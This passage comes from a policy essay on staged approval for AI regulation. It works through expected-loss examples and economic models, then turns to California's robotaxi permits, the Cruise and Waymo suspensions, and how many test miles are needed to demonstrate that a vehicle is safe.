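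### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to adopt an AI rule. In this example with invented numbers, the rule creates a total loss to society of 1 unit in each of two periods, including losses from delayed benefits such as safer cars. The danger is real with probability 0.1. If it is real, society loses 15 units in each period without the rule, and the rule prevents all of that loss. The government wants to minimize the expected total loss.

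If the government learns the truth before the second period, it keeps or adopts the rule only when the danger is real, so the expected cost in that period is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If it learns nothing, it chooses the rule, which costs 1, because the expected harm without it is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. A staged rule halves both the cost of the rule and the harm in the first period.

| Policy in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
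|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, truth learned | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| No rule, nothing learned | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Full rule, truth learned and repeal possible | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Full rule, nothing learned | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Staged rule, truth learned | 0.5 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.25 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Staged rule, nothing learned | 0.5 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

Every policy's loss is 0.9 lower if evidence arrives. If the government learns the truth, waiting has a loss of 1.6, which is lower than that of a full rule that stops all learning. If the government learns nothing, waiting has a loss of 2.5, the highest in the table. With a 50% chance of learning the truth, waiting has an expected loss of 2.05, slightly more than the full rule without learning. Waiting is better than that rule only if the chance exceeds about 56%. A staged rule needs a chance of only about 28%, because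 it has already prevented half the harm.

The 0.9 figure also helps estimate the value of the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. If a government would otherwise wait and learn nothing, a reporting duty that guaranteed an answer would be worth up to 0.9, almost as much as one period of the full rule costs. The duty would be worth nothing if it produced paperwork but no answer.

The ability to repeal a rule matters as much as evidence. If the government learns that the danger was imaginary but cannot repeal the rule, the cost is 1 in each period, for a total of 2.0, the same as if it had learned nothing. A law that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it would bring the cost closer to 1.1, though it could also lapse when the danger is real.

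In the table, when every policy yields an answer, the staged rule's losses are exactly halfway between those of waiting and those of the full rule, whatever the probability of danger. Either waiting or the full rule therefore always does at least as well as staging. Staged approval is the best choice only when the full rule would prevent the evidence from being gathered and the staged rule would not. That is plausible for a ban on release, since nobody can observe how people use a product they can't get, but much less plausible for a requirement to test and report.

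Now make the first-period harm permanent, so that it continues through the second period whatever the government does, and costs 30 instead of 15.

- Waiting and learning the truth costs 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 = 3.1.
- Staging and learning the truth costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 = 2.1.
- The full rule costs 1 + 1 = 2.0 even if it teaches nothing.

The rule that stops learning now costs slightly less than the staged one. If the probability of danger were 0.09 instead of 0.1, the staged rule would cost 1.94 and again be the better choice. Waiting costs much more in both cases because the government discovers the harm too late to do anything about it.

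### What economic models of AI find

Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation for AI, and they disagree about whether to slow down. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

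If a disaster is coming, it is more likely to have arrived the longer society waits, so each year without one makes people a little more confident that it is not coming. The best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up later. In one illustration, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, it would arrive after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Under the same assumptions, 40 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% probability to about 3%.

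In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly when its potential damages are large. Faster growth also makes a disaster worse, and a short delay sacrifices little relative to the gains ahead. Private companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on the free market by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban than to the supervised trials usually given that name.

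Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything unless somebody uses it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 5. Without learning, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 1 in 5. If society learns from use and can freely stop, it can try AI for one period and continue only if it proves harmless. Ignoring discounting, the expected payoff at a probability of µ is then (1 − 5µ) + (1 − µ), which is positive up to 1 in 3. Between 1 in 5 and 1 in 3, society should therefore try AI even though it expects a loss in the first period.

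The two models differ on whether evidence depends on use. Gans calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning", and Acemoglu and Lensman explicitly assume it. They write that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they concede in their conclusion that early use might teach society something. In the worked example, a full rule costs 1.1 under one assumption and 2.0 under the other.

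Gans finds that when AI adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt less of it at first than if there were nothing to learn. A planner who expects it to be harmful may still want to adopt a little to find out whether it is. Irreversibility therefore narrows the gap between the two planners, and both end up with something like staged approval.

The right assumption probably varies by harm. Gans thinks learning in the lab works well when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the study, as drugs and building materials do, and badly when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Researchers can test before release whether a model helps novices with a laboratory procedure, but they cannot learn in a lab how ten years of chatbots will affect the way students learn. For catastrophes, much depends on whether small accidents come first,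 as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no near misses, which makes learning slower.

### Newer models and the case for limited tests

In Gans's reversible case, the chance of learning rises in proportion to use, so society should adopt AI either fully or not at all, never in a small trial. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a test on µ users gives an answer with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1. If α were 0.5, a test on a quarter of κ would have a 50% chance of success, and a test on 1% of κ would have a 10% chance. With α below 1, small tests reveal a lot for their size, so whenever the risk is too high for full release, the best policy begins with a limited one.

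Guerreiro and colleagues also argue that taxing the harm can fail when developers are more optimistic than the regulator, because such developers expect a small bill for damages and release too much. The regulator could correct for this by setting the tax in advance, but only if it knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The policy that works in their model has two steps. The regulator first permits release or requires a test on a limited group, then uses any test results to approve wider release or withdraw the product. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer voluntarily limiting a release.

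This is the closest thing in economics to a formal argument for staged approval of AI, but it depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes the regulator can fully reverse the first release, which rules out open weights. It also measures welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator who is too fearful or too relaxed still counts as reaching the best outcome. Finally, it assumes only one developer and one country. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate. A government that holds back an AI system while a rival releases a similar one may lose the benefits of earlier release without avoiding the harm.

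### If nobody can estimate the probability

All of these calculations start from a probability of harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such probability can be trusted for unprecedented catastrophes. This objection applies directly to Acemoglu and Lensman, who got their 20% by taking a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10% and doubling it to cover lesser misuses. They admit that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about their model's values, so nobody should treat 40 or 60 years as a forecast.

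The worked example depends just as much on an estimate of the danger's probability. A full rule that allows learning and repeal is better than waiting if that probability is above 1 in 15, or about 7%. The threshold is 12.5% if the rule stops learning, and about 3% if learning continues but first-period harm is permanent. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note in *Robust Technology Regulation* that the 25th and 75th percentiles of expert and forecaster estimates of AI's worst risks differ by a factor of about 100. A range that wide, such as 0.2% to 20%, would include all three thresholds. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government cannot use the calculation to decide whether to act or wait.

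We can still compare the costs without weighting them by probability. If the danger is imaginary, waiting costs nothing, the staged rule costs 0.5 and the full rule costs 1, as long as each yields an answer. If the danger is real, the costs are 16, 9 and 2, respectively. People who refuse to name a probability can use these figures to decide how much cost they would accept to avoid the 16. Sunstein would handle a catastrophe of unknown probability in roughly this way. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, count a dislike of unknown odds among the effects that may justify precaution. But the harm of 15 may be as much of a guess as the probability was.

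Comparisons between versions of the same policy are more reliable. At any probability of danger, a full rule that lets evidence in and allows repeal is never worse than one that does neither. Waiting while collecting evidence is never worse than waiting without collecting it, if collecting it costs little. These conclusions are modest, but someone who puts the risk at 0.2% and someone who puts it at 20% can both accept them.

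Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the least about probabilities. Their regulator does not know what a developer will learn, how fast, or whether learning is possible at all, so it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result in the worst case. That policy is a fixed fee followed by a hard limit on how far development may go. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for going further, so it still has every reason to stop if it discovers a danger. Without the limit, the worst case could be arbitrarily bad, because a developer might keep finding just enough good news to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. The regulator does not need to predict how learning will go, but the model still assumes that it and the developer start with the same belief about whether the technology is harmful.

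A fixed limit would hold back a safe technology forever, so Koh and Sanguanmoo let the limit change as the regulator learns. But it should respond only to changes in the regulator's own beliefs, so the regulator needs experts who can judge the evidence independently. *Radical Optionality* argues for building this kind of capacity now, whether or not one is optimistic about AI. In the worked example, a government that waits without anyone able to interpret the results incurs a loss of 2.5 instead of 1.6.

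## Automated vehicle permits in California

California approves self-driving cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a person ready to take over, then tests them with nobody at the wheel, and then opens them to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage and can withdraw or narrow it later, as it did with the two best-known robotaxi companies, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. Both had already reached the last stage when the faults that led to these actions were discovered.

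### The three permits

In 2012 the state legislature told the DMV to write rules for self-driving cars and gave it until January 2015 to finish. The DMV first wrote rules only for the part it understood, testing with a trained driver in the seat, and these took effect in September 2014. A company had to report any crash within ten days, tell the DMV each year how often its drivers had taken over from the software, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

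Rules for cars without drivers took effect in April 2018, more than three years late. The delay did less harm than it might have because companies had spent those years testing on the state's roads under the first set of rules. Hawkins (2018), in *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California*, reported that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received the first driverless permit.

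The stages work as follows.

1. A trained test driver sits at the wheel, watches both the road and the software, and takes over whenever safety requires it.
2. The company tests without a driver and keeps a remote link to the car.
3. The company deploys the cars for public use. The DMV must first give public notice and find that the company has tested enough to satisfy it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury.

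The law firm Covington notes that the regulations never define "unreasonable risk". The standard is as vague as the one in SB 1047, but DMV officials can look at how a company's cars drove in the first two stages before they decide.

Each permit covers only certain roads, speeds, hours and weather, which engineers call the car's operational design domain. A company can therefore be at different stages in different cities, carrying the public in one while its engineers still sit at the wheel in another. It needs the DMV's approval to extend the first city's permit to the second.

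### The second regulator

To carry passengers and charge them, a company with a DMV permit also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines and ride-hailing companies too. Companies in the commission's pilot programmes must offer rides for free, and they need a deployment permit before they can collect fares. The commission also asks companies for a plan to keep passengers safe when there is no driver to help them.

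The second approval can come months after the first. The DMV let Waymo expand into San Diego, Sacramento and other areas on 21 November 2025. Waymo then asked the California Public Utilities Commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to accept an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area and a new vehicle. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted the request on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. Waymo had hoped to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, so the extra step probably delayed it by weeks.

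The two agencies' decisions have also conflicted. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. The city's fire department had objected that robotaxis were getting in the way at emergencies. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

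### What disengagement reports measured

For years the best-known evidence from the first stage was the disengagement report, a yearly count of how often the software had stopped driving or a test driver had taken over. Journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. The count was a poor surrogate measure, which is an early and easily measured result used in place of the outcome that matters.

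In the year to November 2022, Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 17,000. Cruise did more than five times better by that measure, but the state took Cruise's cars off the road within the following year.

A test driver who takes over at the first doubt produces more disengagements than one who waits to see what the software will do, so the ranking favored companies whose drivers waited. It also favored companies that tested on easy roads, because a mile in a quiet suburb counted the same as a mile in the middle of San Francisco, where a car needs more help. The reports covered only testing, so a company's cars dropped out of the figures once they were carrying the public.

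The DMV eventually agreed with the critics. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules says the old reports mixed precautionary and routine interventions with real failures and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing with a driver now report takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation kept the software from doing its share of the driving reliably. The DMV also collects data on hard braking, collisions, miles travelled and cars that get stuck. The collision and mileage data at least give a crash rate, and crashes are harder than disengagements to exclude through narrow definitions.

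Under the new system, a company still decides initially whether its software failed. The DMV adopted the narrower definition at the request of "stakeholders", who argued that the old one led to burdensome overreporting. They had a point, but a regulator that asks only for the important failures won't see the minor ones that might have warned it of other problems.

### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

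Any driver would have struggled to avoid the first impact. But the dragging was the car's fault, because a human driver who had just run someone over would not normally drive on before checking where the victim was.

The DMV met Cruise the next day. The department later said the company had shown it video only up to the car's first stop and had not mentioned that the car moved again. It learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown officials everything. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video in several meetings with officials, but that connection problems had probably spoiled some of the attempts. Nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging to the officials.

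On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers the same day. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it was in effect back at the first stage.

The company halted driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars to change the software, and lost its chief executive within a month. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

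The suspension came 22 days after the crash, which shows that a state can withdraw permission quickly. But the case raises doubts about how the state learns of problems. Cruise had passed both testing stages without anyone noticing that its cars could lose track of a person underneath them, and the fault came to light only after a rare and terrible crash. Officials then needed a tip from another agency to learn what had happened. Casper and colleagues want AI developers to report incidents to their regulators, but that requirement is much less useful when the regulator has no second source to check the report against.

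### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV published draft rules in April 2025, revised them twice after public comment and adopted them on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the changes.

The first is a minimum number of test miles. A company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Covington puts the totals before driverless deployment at 100,000 and 1 million miles, with at least 200,000 of the heavy-vehicle miles in California. The light-vehicle figure is far too small to measure how often a car causes a serious crash, but it should expose faults that occur every few thousand miles.

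A company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It must address at least 14 areas chosen by the DMV. The DMV does not prescribe a single engineering standard, because none covers the whole subject, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. Covington contrasts this with the federal approach. NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it neither approves nor comments on them, and most companies have written only general descriptions.

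California's version has a weakness too. It relies heavily on a company's own summary of its evidence, which seems odd after Cruise. Companies send the DMV a description of the safety case and of how the evidence supports it, but they don't have to share the underlying evidence unless the department asks about something specific. The DMV reasons that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". It probably is, but the department can hire outside experts to help evaluate a safety case, and they could find weak arguments more easily if they saw the evidence.

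Companies also now face further requirements after approval. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days the cars run, and a modification brings further mileage and document requirements. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

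The most important change for staged approval is that the DMV can now impose targeted limits on the size of a company's fleet and on where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. In August 2023, it could only ask Cruise to shrink its fleet. It ordered the country's largest robotaxi company off every freeway in the state within seven months of adopting the new rules.

### Waymo's freeway permit

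The commission cleared Waymo to use freeways in March 2024, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, but the company waited another 20 months before selling driverless freeway rides to the public. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) describes a gradual launch on 12 November in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, starting with riders who had signed up to try new features. Waymo was more cautious than the state required but still missed an important fault.

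On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by one rider, who described a car that drove through cones and swerved around trucks while police sirens sounded. He wrote that he had "felt utterly helpless". Waymo stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, and the DMV imposed its own restrictions.

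In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall of this kind usually involves a software update, without a trip to a garage. The federal filing described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways at the end of July.

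The problem recurred after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from later recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, although Potter dates that incident to 5 November. Around the same time, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers on the shoulder of Interstate 280 while they were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

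On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway. Its statement, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, which puts it back at the first stage there. Its robotaxis continue to operate as before on ordinary streets.

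The order applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which by then included Austin. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its corrections work before the DMV decides whether to lift the order. This requires evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has given no date for its decision.

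Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished updating the software to address it. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix for all 4,488 cars in its fleet and was keeping them off freeways in the meantime.

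### Taking back part of a permit

Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents of October and November, which suggests that the state caught this problem while it was still small, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect to happen with AI more generally. But the people most at risk were construction workers who had not agreed to try the technology, and they had spent weeks within reach of cars that did not reliably recognise a closed lane.

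The first two stages were badly suited to finding this fault. Construction closures can be sudden, brief and different each time, so a test programme may meet few of them. The new data reports might not have revealed the fault quickly either, because a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane hasn't broken down, braked hard, got stuck or hit anything. It would appear in the reports mainly as a breach of traffic law, and only if someone recorded it as one. It is unclear whether the DMV knew about the eight earlier incidents when they happened.

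Waymo's average record did not help much here. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a fleet with that record could still be unreliable near roadworks. A regulator can use an average to decide whether to allow robotaxis at all, but it is of little use in deciding whether to allow them on a particular road.

The power to narrow a permit let the DMV protect the workers on Route 101 without suspending Waymo, which provides more than half a million trips a week across the country. Officials who can only suspend a company or leave it alone may wait for an injury before they act. Removing the freeways made some trips longer but left the rest of the service running. It also fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since the DMV can restore the freeways as easily as it removed them.

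Narrowing a permit works best when the danger is concentrated in particular places. Waymo's problem occurred mostly on freeways, but a Cruise car could have dragged someone on any street in San Francisco, so banning it from certain roads would not have fixed the problem. When the fault is in how the system interprets its surroundings, a smaller fleet exposes fewer people, but each of them faces the same risk.

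It is harder to decide when to widen the permit again, because a company's announcement of a fix is weak evidence that the fix works. Waymo went back to the freeways in July because it had changed its software, but by October its cars were driving into closed lanes again. In November NHTSA began investigating whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal. The conditions in the November order at least require Waymo to show that its fix works, though they do not say how many closed lanes its cars must handle correctly before the DMV is satisfied.

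### Arizona and Texas

The permit system did stop one company before anyone was hurt. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that the cars didn't need one because a person sat at the wheel. One of the cars was filmed running a red light on the first day. Within a week, the DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where companies needed no special permit and Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the cars with "open arms and wide open roads".

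On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The test driver was looking at her phone. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one some months earlier.

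The board mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the death. Arizona could therefore withdraw permission about as quickly as California, but it lacked any serious check at the start.

Herzberg's death is better evidence about the first stage of California's system, testing with a driver on board, than about the difference between states. That stage is supposedly the safest, yet the car that killed her had a test driver. Uber got a California permit in March 2017, so the same car with the same distracted driver could have killed someone in San Francisco. California's driver training rules and paperwork requirements might have made Uber more careful, but nobody can show that they would have saved her. A human supervisor offers good protection only while paying attention,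 and people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention.

Texas had even lighter rules for years. A 2017 law let companies run driverless cars if the vehicles were insured, recorded data and could obey traffic law, and it barred cities from adding rules. Under a 2025 law, companies must now get state authorisation before they operate commercially without a driver, mostly by certifying that they meet a list of conditions. They do not have to complete a set number of miles or submit a safety case. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles prove dangerous.

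The difference affects where companies go first. When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, its California permit allowed only testing with a driver. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), Aurora, a Silicon Valley company, had been testing self-driving trucks in Texas since 2025. California did not allow them on its roads at the time.

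California requires a million test miles before a heavy vehicle can be deployed without a driver, but up to 800,000 of them can come from other states. California can therefore keep stricter rules and still learn from use, as in Gans's model, while Texas residents take most of the early risk. Evidence about trucks would have arrived later if every state had California's rules, but fewer people would have been checking it under the old Texas rules nationwide.

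### The suit against the truck rules

The April rules also ended California's ban on self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. In August, the DMV gave the first testing permits for such trucks to Aurora and Kodiak. The permits are narrow, as Popa (2026) describes in *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*. A safety driver must stay at the wheel, and the trucks must keep off roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless these are on a direct route between destinations. Kodiak started with a handful of trucks, mostly near its office in Mountain View.

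On 5 August, a few days before the permits came out, the truck drivers' union Teamsters California asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the regulations. The union has an interest in keeping drivers in trucks, but its legal argument is about procedure. It says the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users.

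Under the DMV's sequence of permits, companies produce most of the safety evidence as they go, beginning with a driver on board. The union wants the state to gather more evidence before the first truck sets off. The DMV's approach seems better for assessing crash risk, since a study on paper can't show how a truck will behave and the first permits expose few people. The union's case is stronger on jobs, because half a million miles of testing won't show what happens to truck drivers' wages. By the time that effect is visible, freight companies may have rebuilt their business around trucks that don't need drivers.

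The same package of rules that allows heavy trucks also requires new data reports and a safety case, and lets the DMV limit a fleet. If a court set aside the whole package rather than just the truck provisions, the DMV might lose some of the tools it needs to supervise the robotaxis already on the road.

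## What test miles can prove about vehicle safety

California requires 50,000 test miles in each testing stage before a company can open a driverless car to the public. A fault that causes a crash every few hundred miles will show up many times in that distance, but a fault that rarely kills may not show up at all. A car a hundred times as deadly as a human driver would still have about a 95% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

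### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a car crashes at a rate of r per mile and every mile carries the same independent risk. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

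After n miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n per mile. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean record alone can't show that.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. A single death during the test would raise the 95% figure to about 435 million miles.

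A clean record is the kind of proof that takes the fewest miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to estimate a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that a car is safer than human drivers when it is 20% safer.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
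| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than humans, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from n = λ[(1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ)]², where n is the number of miles needed, H is the human rate and λ is the car's. The constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. A car with a death rate 5% below the human one would need 215 billion miles.

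Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo's published total rose by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Companies can now reach the mileage that looked impossible in 2016, but only because regulators let the cars carry passengers before any company had driven that far.

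### What 50,000 miles are good for

If a car finishes California's 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/50,000, or one crash per 16,700 miles. Human drivers crash much less often. Nationally, they have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, which is one per 526,000 miles, or about one per 262,000 after an allowance for unreported crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) cites a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which human drivers on city streets had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000. A crash-free 50,000 miles is therefore compatible with a car that crashes almost 15 times as often as those drivers.

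Driving this distance also does little to distinguish good cars from ordinary ones. An average human driver would have an 82% chance of finishing without a crash, and a car with Waymo's crash rate in the same study, 1.28 per million miles, would have a 94% chance. A car with ten times the human crash rate would have only a 13% chance, so the test would usually expose it.

In the first stage of testing, a human driver takes over when the software is about to make a mistake, so a clean record reflects the safety of the car and driver together and can overstate how safe the software is alone. Engineers can replay each takeover to judge whether a crash would have followed, but the result then depends on the company's own reconstruction.

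Short tests can find gross faults. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate it would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles, and 1,000 miles would almost certainly be enough to reveal the problem. They also tested it for 14 driving skills and found that it had only six. That result is more useful to an engineer than a mileage total because it shows which skills to fix.

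California's threshold makes sense as a way to screen out systems that are nowhere near ready, and as a period in which a company has to run its cars and report their malfunctions. It can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Raising the threshold would help only up to a point. A large company could drive the roughly 740,000 miles without a crash needed to rule out a rate above 4.06 crashes per million miles. But a car exactly as safe as a human driver would fail that test 95% of the time, and even a car with Waymo's crash rate would fail it about 60% of the time. A fairer test would allow some crashes and require more miles, but no test of a practical length before release could establish how a car's death rate compares with a human driver's.

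### Waymo's record so far

Most of the evidence is about Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and no federal rule makes its competitors do the same. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

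| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's own count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

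The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes. Waymo's December 2025 figures, which cover 170.7 million miles, also imply about three, so the count apparently didn't rise over the next 100 million miles. That is encouraging, but the latest count could still go up, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

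The size of the benefit varies with the kind of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and seven involving pedestrians, compared with 93. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 instead of 169, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them another driver probably hit the Waymo, which software has a limited ability to prevent.

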